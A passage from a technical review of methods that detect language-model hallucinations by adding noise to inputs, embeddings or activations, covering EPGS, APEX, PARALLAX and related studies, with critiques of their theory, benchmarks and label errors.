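Where the noise enters doesn't determine what kind of uncertainty it measures either. Ren, Luo and Li (2026) point out in *APEX* that any change to a network's input also changes its activations, so perturbing the input is a restricted way of perturbing the activations. Liu and colleagues can fairly claim that their vector is a change to the model, because it is the same for every question.

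### What would justify a label?

*APEX* also contains the most relevant experiments, though they are on image classifiers. Ren and colleagues add Gaussian noise after every layer, run the classifier on the same picture many times, and record how often the predicted class changes.

In one experiment, researchers removed all the pictures of one class, then gave its label to a random half of the pictures of another class. If the classes were ships and horses, the network would see no ships, and half the horses would be labelled "ship". More such pictures could never show which label a horse should get, so the uncertainty between the two labels is aleatoric. Activation noise steadily moved predictions from the original label to the reassigned one, while noise in the input or the weights had no such consistent effect. This is evidence that activation noise does not measure only epistemic uncertainty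 and is not interchangeable with weight noise. The null result for weight noise is weaker evidence, because it could depend on the scale of noise the researchers chose.

Two other results suggest that sensitivity to activation noise reflects both randomness in the data and epistemic uncertainty. Networks trained with a larger share of random labels changed their predictions under weaker noise, which again links sensitivity to randomness in the data. But predictions also changed under weaker noise for pictures with high memorisation scores, which measure how much a network's success on an example depends on having that example in its training set. That dependence is much closer to epistemic uncertainty.

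A direct test on a language model would have to vary the amount of training data, which none of these teams reports doing. Someone could write documents about invented people and fine-tune a small model on them. Some facts would appear once and others fifty times in different words. A third group would also appear fifty times, but half the documents would give one answer and half another, such as red or blue for a person's favourite colour. An epistemic score should be lower for facts that appear fifty times than for those that appear once, even when the answers are evenly split, while an aleatoric score should stay high for the split facts. Fine-tuning the model twenty times on different samples of the documents would show how much the resulting models disagree, which could then be compared with the scores from adding noise.

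The fruit example suggests that answer entropy under greedy decoding would probably fall for the facts with one answer but stay high for the split ones, however many documents there were.

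## Does a stable answer mean that the model knows it?

Both stable and unstable answers can be right or wrong. A model that gives the same answer in ten noisy runs out of ten may therefore not know the answer, and one whose answer keeps changing may not be guessing.

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Darwin was born in 1809 | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon |
| Unstable | The capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is Kinshasa | A guessed birth year for an obscure chemist |

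The Darwin and chemist examples fit the assumption behind noise methods. Training text repeats Darwin's dates so often that 1809 has a large lead over every other year, while the possible years for the chemist are nearly tied.

Training text also repeats myths, so a myth can have as large a lead over other answers as a fact. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* calls such errors stubborn hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model gives with high confidence and repeats across samples. It proposes a way to detect them.

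The Kinshasa example shows that a model's answer can be unstable even when the model knows it. Kinshasa is the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Brazzaville is the capital of the Republic of the Congo. A model that knows both capitals has to use the word "Democratic" to choose between them, so noise in that word's embedding can move some probability from Kinshasa to Brazzaville. A model that answers "Kinshasa" to any question about a Congo knows less, but its answer is more stable because noise in "Democratic" hardly affects it. Its answer would be just as stable when it wrongly gave Kinshasa as the capital of the Republic of the Congo.

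A right answer can also be unstable because the model was lucky. In the algebra problem that Wen and colleagues describe, the model correctly wrote "34" but wrote a wrong number in six out of ten rewrites. This instability does reflect uncertainty. A high score alone can't show whether a right answer is lucky, like "34", or depends on one detail of the prompt, like "Kinshasa".

### How often do stable answers turn out to be right?

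Jerge and Evans's results for a distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K give a rough idea of how common each combination is. The model's answers were unanimous on 31.4% of questions, and 95.2% of those unanimous answers were right. Its overall accuracy was 62.0%. If a unanimous answer is the same as the ordinary one, these figures imply the following counts per 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
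| All five answers agree | 299 | 15 |
| Some disagree | 321 | 365 |

Agreement was strong evidence that an answer was right. But the model's ordinary answer was also right on nearly half of the questions where there was disagreement, so disagreement was only weak evidence of an error. Some of the disagreement probably comes from feeding hidden states back into a model that wasn't trained for it.

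Bayes' rule shows what the strength of this evidence depends on:

odds of right, if stable = overall odds of right × (share of right answers that are stable) / (share of wrong answers that are stable)

In this case, 48% of the right answers were stable, compared with 4% of the wrong ones, so stability multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 12. On questions about popular myths, wrong answers might be as stable as right ones, and stability would then leave the odds unchanged.

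The ratio seems to fall below 1 in one result from *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which tested 22 ways of detecting hallucinations. One method samples ten answers, measures how much each coordinate of the hidden states varies between them, and uses a small classifier to turn these variances into a score. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this method's AUROC was 27%, so wrong answers usually scored lower than right ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to "confident myths" having low variance.

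That explanation is incomplete, because a classifier trained on labelled examples should have learned that low variance indicates a myth, and so scored above 50%. The split between training and test data may explain the result. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and the test used 817 right and 817 wrong answers, so each question probably appears twice with opposite labels. If one copy is in the training data and the other in the test data, a classifier that has learned to link a question with its training label will tend to predict the wrong label for the test copy.

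The same classifier did well on two other datasets, with an AUROC of 78% on RAGTruth (answers based on given documents) and 82% on HaluBench (questions from several fields). The text of *PARALLAX* reports that every method scored between 43% and 57% on RAGTruth, which contradicts its results table. If the table is correct, variation between answers can be a useful signal on some kinds of question.

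### What low variance can prove

Mi and colleagues' theorem, which gave a reason to keep noise mild, also shows how far low variance can support a prediction. As before, Z is a noisy prediction of the true value Y, and V is the variance of Z. The average noisy prediction, E[Z], has error C = |E[Z] − Y|.

The proof starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its own average. For any distance s greater than zero,

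Pr(|Z − E[Z]| ≥ s) ≤ V / s²

The distance from a prediction to the truth can't exceed its distance to the average plus the distance from the average to the truth:

|Z − Y| ≤ |Z − E[Z]| + C

An error of at least t, for a t greater than C, therefore requires Z to be at least t − C away from its average. Putting s = t − C into Chebyshev's inequality gives

Pr(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ V / (t − C)²

(One line of the proof in the paper's appendix leaves out a "1 −", but the result is correct.)

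Suppose the true answer is 10 and the noisy predictions cluster around 7 with a variance of 0.01. Their standard deviation is only 0.1, but C is 3.

| Size of error | Upper limit on its probability |
| --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 0.25% |
| 4 or more | 1% |
| 3.5 or more | 4% |
| 3.1 or more | 100% |
| 3 or more | None |

The predictions are off by about 3 every time, though hardly ever by as much as 4. A second model whose predictions average 10 with a variance of 0.25 would be off by 3 or more at most 2.8% of the time. Its variance is 25 times as high, so ranking the models by variance would favour the worse one.

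The average squared error is V + C². For the first model this is 0.01 + 9, so variance accounts for about a thousandth of the error. Adding the same number to every prediction changes C but not V, so measuring variance cannot reveal an error that all the noisy predictions share. For example, a model that always outputs 7 has zero variance even when 7 is wrong.

Low variance is therefore evidence of a correct prediction only where the average prediction is close to the truth. Mi and colleagues compared V alone with the full bound for sharpening images, where they could calculate C from the original high-resolution pictures. When they added noise, V had a correlation of 0.29 with the error at each pixel, compared with 0.58 for the full bound. With dropout, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.59. When they rotated and flipped the image, the gap was much smaller, at 0.39 against 0.42. The full bound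 has an advantage because C is itself an error, but the results show how much of the error can lie outside V.

Variance isn't a useful measure for written answers like "Kinshasa" and "Brazzaville", but measuring how often they agree has a similar limit. If 90% of noisy runs give the same answer, then either at least 90% of the runs are right or at most 10% are, depending on whether that answer is correct. Agreement alone doesn't show which of these is the case.

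### Noise does poorly on biographies

Wen and colleagues found a task where sensitivity to noise predicts errors poorly. In FactScore, a model writes biographies of well-known people, and the detector has to tell false statements from true ones. The AUROC of their two noise scores ranged from about 58% to 68%. Graph Uncertainty, a method based on how claims recur across several generated biographies, scored between 78% and 89%.

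Graph Uncertainty has the advantage of using several biographies, but noise didn't beat simpler scores computed from a single answer either. In an earlier version of the paper, low token probability detected false statements better than random or adversarial noise for all three models. For Mistral, token probability had an AUROC of 65%, while both kinds of noise had 51%.

They suggest this is because factual errors depend less on the preceding text than reasoning errors do. When a model writes that someone was born in 1923, it mostly uses what its parameters store about that person. Noise in the embeddings doesn't change the parameters, so it tests how the model uses its input text and may not affect a false fact stored in the parameters. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when silencing attention heads. Detection worked better when the answer was in a passage than when the model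 had to recall it.

The ranking reverses for reasoning. In the test of finding the first wrong step, Graph Uncertainty put that step in the top 10% for 15% to 31% of responses, while the noise scores did so for 28% to 45%. Wen and colleagues had to adapt Graph Uncertainty for this test by grouping sentences with similar embeddings. This grouping may have weakened the method, because "Claire is now left midfielder" and "Claire is now right midfielder" are very similar sentences with different meanings.

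Adding noise also works less well for judging whether a whole solution is right. The earlier version of the paper averaged each token score over the solution and compared the results with agreement among 20 sampled answers, for four models, each on GSM8K and a set of algebra problems.

| Score | Range of AUROC over the eight comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Low token probability | 52% to 83% |
| Random noise | 50% to 75% |
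| Adversarial noise | 57% to 84% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 87% to 96% |

Agreement did best in all eight. Averaging puts the noise scores at a disadvantage because it dilutes the effect of any one sensitive token. But a solution whose tokens are mostly stable can still be wrong.

Qwen listed the second-oldest of five vehicles, a tractor, as the second-newest, and adding noise did not single out the error. The first piece of the wrong word, "Tr", had a higher uncertainty score than its neighbours, but harmless words such as "ranking" and "Newest" scored higher still. The reason is unclear. The current version of the paper calls this a confident error, while the earlier version said that Qwen had many possible ways of phrasing its answer, which raised the scores of words that weren't mistakes. An error can rank too low because the wrong answer is stable under noise or because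 correct words are unstable, and both may have happened here.

### Uncertain, or only dependent on earlier text?

Wen and colleagues note that sensitive tokens may be the ones that carry information from earlier reasoning. A token could therefore score high even when the model is not uncertain. In a puzzle about who is lying, Llama correctly concluded that Vernell was lying, but later wrote that Vernell was "telling the truth". Noise lowered the probability of "telling" from 0.439 to 0.401, while the probability of "says", in the same sentence, stayed at 0.999.

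The word "telling" is wrong, but the model also had to work it out from an earlier conclusion, whereas the wording of the puzzle practically determines "says". The two tokens would probably have differed in sensitivity even if the model had correctly written "lying". If reasoning errors occur mostly at words that the model has to work out from earlier conclusions, a score that only measured dependence on earlier text would find many of them.

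A fairer test would compare only wrong conclusions with right ones, so that filler words couldn't make the method look good. In the football problem, for example, one could collect every statement of a player's new position, keep those with similar token probabilities, and check whether the wrong positions still have higher scores.

There is some evidence that sensitivity to noise reflects more than dependence. Adding noise identified fragile correct steps better than looking for low token probability did, and it improved error detection in all fifteen of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. But the link between sensitivity and error may be much weaker on a new kind of question, as it was for biographies.

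### Experiments that would separate the two readings

Three experiments could help to show whether a noise score reflects missing knowledge or only how the model responds to its prompt.

| Change | If the score reflects missing knowledge | If it reflects the response to the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about a known fact in ambiguous words | Stays low | Rises |
| Train on more documents about a fact | Falls | Need not fall |
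| Put the answer in the prompt | Stays the same | Changes |

To test the effect of ambiguity, a researcher could ask for the capital of each Congo by its full name, keep only the models that get both right, and then ask them "What is the capital of Congo?" These models have learned both facts, so any rise in the uncertainty score comes from the wording. If the score rises, the researcher should compare it with the score for clear questions about facts that the model hasn't learned. If the two are similar, a high score can't show whether the question is ambiguous or the model hasn't learned the answer.

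In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) tested seven uncertainty scores that don't use noise. They ran four models on 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions, and a person judged the answers. For every model, the entropy of sampled answers was worse at detecting errors on the ambiguous questions, by 1 to 6 points of AUROC. With 100 questions in each group, differences this small could be due to chance. The two groups may also differ in difficulty.

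The experiment on training frequency could use the documents about invented people described earlier. Invented people have no real birth years, so a stable answer about a fact that appeared fifty times would show only that the model had learned what it read. The experiment could also repeat a false statement about a real person fifty times. If noise then didn't change the false answer, a low score would be a sign of frequent exposure, whether or not the text was true. Comparing facts to which the model gives equal token probabilities would also help, because a score that falls only as probability rises gives no information beyond the probability.

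Supplying the answer in the prompt tests whether the score depends on what the model learned in training. Suppose the prompt includes a note that the obscure chemist was born in 1871. The model can copy the year and will probably repeat it in every noisy run, although it learned nothing more about the chemist in training. If the prompt gives a wrong year and the model copies it, the answer will be stable and wrong. Rescoring might behave differently from regeneration, because the copied year depends heavily on one earlier token, and noise in that token's embedding could affect the year's probability.

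*Probing LLM Hallucination from Within* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) alters the key entities in a question and uses the resulting variation in token probabilities to distinguish faithful, misaligned and fabricated answers. Changing an entity often changes the right answer. For example, the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is Kinshasa, but the capital of the Republic of the Congo is Brazzaville. If the model still answers "Kinshasa" after "Democratic" is removed from the question, that stability is a sign of a problem.

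### Errors in the benchmarks and labels

Some popular benchmarks put answers in the prompt, which can make a detector look much better than it is. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found this problem in four of the six datasets they used. On one, HaluEval, a score that compares only the wording of the answers, without running the model, had an AUROC of 98%. A classifier that uses the hidden states scored 96% on the original data but only 62% when the model wrote its own answers. Another table in the paper gives 91% for the original data, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large either way.

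Someone who rescored ready-made true and false answers might only detect that the false ones came from a different writer or language model. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring answers that the model has just written, and Wen and colleagues avoid it by rescoring each model's own solutions.

Errors in the labels are harder to avoid. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated judge, such as a language model or a measure of word overlap, to decide which answers were right. Only 14 of the 61 checked the judge against human judgments.

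Even random labelling errors hurt good scores more than bad ones. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and *b* the share labelled right that are really wrong. If these errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

measured AUROC − 50% = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 50%)

With *a* and *b* both at 10%, a true AUROC of 92% becomes about 84%, while one of 60% becomes 58%. Ilia and Aziz found this kind of distortion with real judges. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the best score had an AUROC of 92% with human labels, and it lost 11 points on average with good judges and 22 with mediocre ones. The worst score had an AUROC of 69% with human labels, and it lost 7 points with good judges and 5 with mediocre ones.

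Random labelling errors can only pull an AUROC towards 50%, but the AUROCs of some weak scores rose. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, entropy had the lowest AUROC with human labels, at 67%, but gained 29 points on average with the worst judges and usually came first. Such a gain requires labelling errors that correlate with the score. Answer length could cause this correlation, because long answers tend to have higher entropy and an exact-match judge will mark many of them wrong.

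These problems affect some of the noise experiments more than others. Software can reliably check answers to GSM8K and CSQA because they are numbers and letters. In the search for the first wrong step, people agreed with 93.9% of GPT-5.6's labels. If noise found the mislabelled steps only at the chance rate of 10%, perfect labels would raise its best result from 45% to about 47%. Label errors matter more for Khanmohammadi and colleagues' open-ended questions, where a language model judged the answers and the average gain was very small.

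Random label errors can't explain why noise did so badly on biographies. The same labels apply to every score, so correcting for such errors would widen the gap between noise and Graph Uncertainty. Errors that favour Graph Uncertainty could explain part of the gap, for example if the benchmark marks true but rarely mentioned details as false. Those details would seldom recur in other biographies, so Graph Uncertainty would flag them and the benchmark would count that as correct.

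## Can noise expose errors that the model repeats with confidence?

Agreement between noisy runs can't reveal stubborn hallucinations, the false answers that a model repeats with confidence. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, by Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), builds this limit into its formal definition. A false answer to a question x is stubborn if small random changes ε to the question's embeddings hardly change the model's output:

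average over ε of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + ε) ) ≤ δ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, and δ is a small tolerance. Well-learned facts meet the same condition, so we can't distinguish them from confidently repeated errors by measuring only how far the output moves under such noise. Liew and colleagues therefore measure how noise changes a gradient inside the model, a method they call embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity (EPGS).

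### How common are confident errors?

Estimates of how often models repeat errors with confidence vary, partly because researchers define confidence differently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the wrong greedy answer. They counted such errors on science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent ones.

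Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92% when the wrong answers in the test were inconsistent, and 36% to 54% when they were self-consistent. The low figures follow almost directly from how the team selected the errors. If every wrong answer and 80% of the right ones have an entropy of 0, no wrong answer can score higher than a right one, and the ties give an AUROC of 40%. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors, with their AUROC falling from 86–96% to 75–86%.

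Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied errors on questions that the model can answer. They kept questions that a model got right six times out of six, then asked them again after a new introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Of the resulting errors, 10% to 40% had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), puts the range at 9% to 43%. It also reports that shifting the model's activations in a "truthful" direction corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it couldn't. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a threshold, and calls false answers "delusions" when the model's estimated belief in them is above it.

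In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues, a different team from Kim, Ji and colleagues, tested whether a model's errors persist when the question is reworded. They worded each question about ten ways and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B answered wrongly, 36% were answered wrongly every time, with no expression of doubt. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these remaining errors on average, though their results varied widely.

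In the 36% figure, "confident" means only that the wording expresses no doubt. A model that gave ten different wrong answers to the same question would still count as confident if it stated each one without hedging, though a consistency score would easily detect its uncertainty. The 36% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors are stubborn hallucinations.

### How EPGS works

The method scores one finished answer in five steps.

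1. Ask the question at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding.
2. Use a separate program to find the main named entity in the answer. For "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan", this is "Christopher Nolan".
3. Treat the model's own answer as if it were correct, and compute the loss on the entity's tokens. The loss is the negative log-probability, so it is low when the model is confident.
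4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters of the last transformer block. Do this once with the ordinary question and once with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) added to the question's embeddings.
5. Combine the two gradients into a score:

S = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy))

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the clean gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. If noise turns it into (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.2. If noise turns it into (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 5. A high score is supposed to indicate an error.

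Wen and colleagues also use a gradient to compute their token scores, but they take it with respect to the embeddings. EPGS computes how the last block's parameters would have to change to make the answer more likely, then tests whether noise in the question alters the direction of that change.

Selecting the entity matters most when answers are full sentences. Without this step, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B fell by less than 1 point on TriviaQA but by about 8 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. EPGS took 263 seconds on TriviaQA for this model, about twice as long as the entropy-based methods but less than a tenth as long as two methods that analyse hidden states.

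### Flat facts and sharp errors

The theory concerns the shape of the loss around the model's trained parameters. Changing the parameters slightly barely affects the loss in a flat region but raises it steeply in a sharp one. For a single parameter w, a loss of ½λw² has curvature λ and gradient λw, so moving w from 0 to 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.1 if λ = 1, but 10 if λ = 100. With many parameters, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes the curvature, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the largest curvature in any direction.

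Liew and colleagues suppose that facts lie in flat regions, because a model learns them from many contexts and stores them redundantly. They also suppose that errors that the model repeats with confidence lie in sharp regions, because the model memorised them from sparse or noisy text.

Computing the Hessian of a large model is expensive, so they use noise in the embeddings as a substitute for noise in the parameters. Suppose noise changes the vector h entering a weight matrix W by Δh. The same output would result from leaving h alone and changing the matrix by

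ΔW = W Δh hᵀ / ‖h‖²

If ν is the equivalent parameter change, and the gradient is zero without noise, then a Taylor expansion gives

‖g_noisy‖ ≲ λ_max ‖ν‖

Each step in this argument has a gap. Two changes that produce the same output need not produce the same gradient. If W = 2 and h = 1, raising h to 1.5 and raising W to 3 both give an output of 3, but the derivative of the output with respect to W is h, which is 1.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so the gradient in a sharp region can be large but doesn't have to be.

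The theorem's assumption of a zero gradient is harder to reconcile with the score. If ‖g_clean‖ were zero, S would be zero for every answer, so the score can distinguish right answers from wrong ones only where the assumption fails. The assumption will often fail, because training minimises the average loss over a huge amount of text and leaves nonzero gradients on individual answers.

The theorem also limits the length of the noisy gradient, which the score S doesn't measure. If noise made the gradient a hundred times longer without changing its direction, S would be 0. Liew and colleagues reply that a large random change to a gradient will usually change its direction too. This is plausible in a space with millions of dimensions, but it isn't part of the proof.

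### The Hessian check

They also tested the theory directly by computing λ_max for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors from TriviaQA. Llama-3-8B gave each answer a probability above 80%. λ_max had a correlation of 0.855 with the EPGS score and was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the facts.

This is good evidence that the score is related to curvature. But both may partly reflect the model's ordinary confidence, which can still vary a lot above 80%. As with Wen and colleagues' scores, the length of a token's gradient is (1 − p)‖∇d‖, where p is the token's probability and d its log-odds. With two possible tokens, the curvature has a similar form:

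λ_max ≈ p(1 − p) ‖∇d‖²

This formula leaves out the curvature of d. Both the gradient and λ_max shrink towards zero as p approaches 1. If ∇d had the same length for every answer, λ_max would be about 2.4 times as large for errors with a probability of 95% as for facts with a probability of 98%, which is almost the whole reported difference. Comparing each error with a fact of nearly equal probability would show how much of the difference remains.

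Critics in the literature on generalisation object that sharpness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling can make a flat region sharp without changing the network's outputs. Liew and colleagues answer that they compare questions within one fixed model. That avoids comparing different models, but two versions of a model with identical outputs could still rank the same questions differently. Suppose the gradients for two questions are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the first question's gradient is longer. If rescaling divides the first component of each gradient by 4 and multiplies the second by 4, the gradients become (0.75, 4) and (0.25, 8), and the second question's gradient is now longer.

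### Results on all answers and on consistent ones

EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets when answers were labeled right or wrong using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, it reached 81.3%, compared with 72.3% for the next-best method. When the labels were based on word overlap instead, EPGS led in only 6 of the 12. The choice of labels affected other methods even more. For Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, semantic entropy scored 48% with one kind of label and 75% with the other.

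To study stubborn errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question at a temperature of 1.0 and kept only the questions whose answers were highly consistent. The table gives the AUROC on these questions, using BERTScore labels.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Best of six rivals | EPGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 68.7 | 68.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 58.4 | 62.2 | 73.7 |
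| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 61.2 | 67.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.3 | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 59.2 | 66.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 71.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |

EPGS led by more than 11 points on SQuAD for both models, but by less than 3 points on the other datasets. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, it led by only half a point.

The competing method that reached 76.1% was a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many sampled answers fall into each group of meanings. If all the answers had agreed, it would have given every question a score of 0 and had an AUROC of 50%. So some disagreement remained on these questions, and the test doesn't fully isolate stubborn errors. Filtering with five samples is also lenient, because an answer with a probability of 80% will appear all five times about a third of the time. And the team's definition requires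 the output to be stable under embedding noise, but they selected these questions by sampling tokens and didn't check for that stability.

Some labels are also doubtful. For example, the paper presents "GED" as a persistent error on a question about which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school, but the dataset's answer, "elementary school education certificate", looks worse.

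### How much does the noise contribute?

The paper reports that changing the size of the noise moves the AUROC by less than 2%, but its results for all answers show much larger changes for Llama-2-7B.

| σ | Llama-2, TriviaQA | Llama-2, SQuAD | Llama-2, Natural Questions | Llama-3, TriviaQA | Llama-3, SQuAD | Llama-3, Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 81.3 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
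| 0.01 | 76.4 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
| 0.1 | 76.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 | 81.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| 1 | 75.6 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.9 |

On SQuAD, Llama-2's AUROC ranges from 69.2% to 79.8% across the four settings of σ, falling and then rising as σ increases. The default σ of 0.1 gives the lowest AUROC of the four on both SQuAD and Natural Questions for both models, so the main results don't come from picking the most favourable σ.

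The default noise is also large. Its length is 8 times that of the original embeddings for Llama-2-7B, 14 times for Llama-3-8B and 47 times for Mistral-7B, so the original question almost disappears. Liew and colleagues take the method's success with this much noise as a sign that sharpness extends over large regions, but their theorem covers only small disturbances. At σ = 0.001, the value Wen and colleagues use, the noise is about 14% as long as the embeddings for Llama-3-8B, which is much closer to a local test.

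The kind of disturbance doesn't seem to matter much either. Replacing the noise with a blank prompt gave Llama-3-8B AUROCs of 81.5%, 76.0% and 75.9% on the three datasets, and adding "I just drank a coffee." did almost as well. Dropout also came close to EPGS, which the paper presents as proof that embedding noise and parameter noise are equivalent. But a blank prompt is nothing like parameter noise and does nearly as well, so the match with dropout is weak evidence of equivalence. The comparison may also contain a copying error, because the results for the prompt "Please answer this:" match those for EPGS to four decimal places in all six columns.

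All these versions of the score include the factor ‖g_clean‖, which involves no noise. Liew and colleagues varied the noise, the entity selection, the temperature and the source of the gradient, but they didn't report how well ‖g_clean‖ alone detects errors. If it did as well as the full score, the noisy pass would be unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that the score reflects more than token probabilities. Taking the gradient from the output matrix instead of the last block lowered AUROC for Llama-2-7B to between 49% and 58% on the three factual datasets. The length of that gradient depends mainly on token probabilities, so if the score reflected only those, AUROC should have fallen less. However, this comparison covers all answers, not only the consistent ones.

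### Rare facts and popular myths

Even if the hypothesis about curvature is right, it mostly concerns how a model learned an answer, not whether the answer is true. The theory links flat regions to many varied contexts and sharp regions to sparse ones, which gives these predictions:

| | Common in varied texts | Rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Darwin's birth year: flat | An obscure chemist's birth year: sharp |
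| False | The Great Wall is visible from the Moon: flat | An error memorised from one web page: sharp |

EPGS should work on the Darwin example and the memorised error, but it would probably flag the chemist's real birth year and miss the myth. Liew and colleagues acknowledge the problem with rare facts, but argue that flagging them is desirable where mistakes have serious consequences, because the model's knowledge of such facts is fragile. That may suit someone who can look up every flagged answer, but the score doesn't reliably separate wrong answers about rare facts from correct ones.

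The EPGS paper describes the false answers in TruthfulQA as brittle memorisation, and doesn't make an exception for popular myths. EPGS scored between 66% and 70% on that dataset for three models, while semantic entropy scored between 42% and 55%, so EPGS does detect some errors on questions that invite misconceptions. But sharp curvature around myths isn't the simplest explanation, because nobody checked the curvature on this dataset or restricted the test to answers the model repeats. Asking the model whether its answer was false did almost as well for Llama-3-8B, at 69% against 70% for EPGS.

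The errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* don't fit the hypothesis easily either, because the model has learned the right answer and gives it when the prompt has a different introduction.

### Disturbing the model's judgment of its answer

In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead expect noise to affect right answers more than wrong ones. They show the model a question and the answer it gave, and ask whether the answer is true or false. Then they insert a "noise prompt" before this request and measure how far a hidden state in a middle layer moves.

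The noise prompt begins as a short sentence that changes the style but not the meaning. A small trained network then adjusts its embeddings for each question. Another trained network, the encoder, converts the hidden states with and without the noise prompt into vectors z̃ and z, and the score is

1 − cos(z, z̃)

A high score indicates a right answer. Luo and colleagues train both networks on 100 labelled answers. The loss is max(0, cos − 0.3) for right answers and max(0, 0.7 − cos) for wrong ones, so training makes the hidden states move further for right answers than for wrong ones.

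On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC over four datasets was 75.4%, compared with 71.7% for a linear probe, the best competing method. Without the encoder, the average fell to 65.8%. Much of the performance therefore comes from training on labels rather than from the raw movement of the hidden states.

To check their expectation, Luo and colleagues tried to reverse the training objective by swapping the thresholds 0.3 and 0.7, and the AUROC fell to 67.6%. But according to their formulas, the loss with swapped thresholds still lowers the cosine for right answers and raises it for wrong ones, only with looser targets. To reverse the objective, they would have had to swap the two labels.

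The results don't show whether the method can detect errors that the model repeats with confidence, because the team never separated confident or repeated errors from the rest. The closest test is TruthfulQA, where the method scored 73.4%, compared with 68.7% for the linear probe and 58.9% for semantic entropy. With two other kinds of automatic label, its lead over the next-best method fell from 4.8 points to 0.9 and 1.5.

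Their reasoning also gives little reason to expect that noise will expose these errors. They argue that noise can obscure the evidence behind a right answer, whereas a wrong answer has little evidence to obscure and the model's confidence in it is already low or unstable. But the model is highly confident in a stubborn error, so by this argument noise should affect it much as it affects a right answer.

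### Using a second model

Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors by using a second model. They gave this second model the original model's answer, trained a classifier on its hidden states, and combined the result with a classifier for the original model. When training and testing used the same dataset, this raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1.5 to 8.2 points.

A second model can help expose repeated errors because models often repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the best combination of the two models gave no weight to the smaller model's own hidden states.
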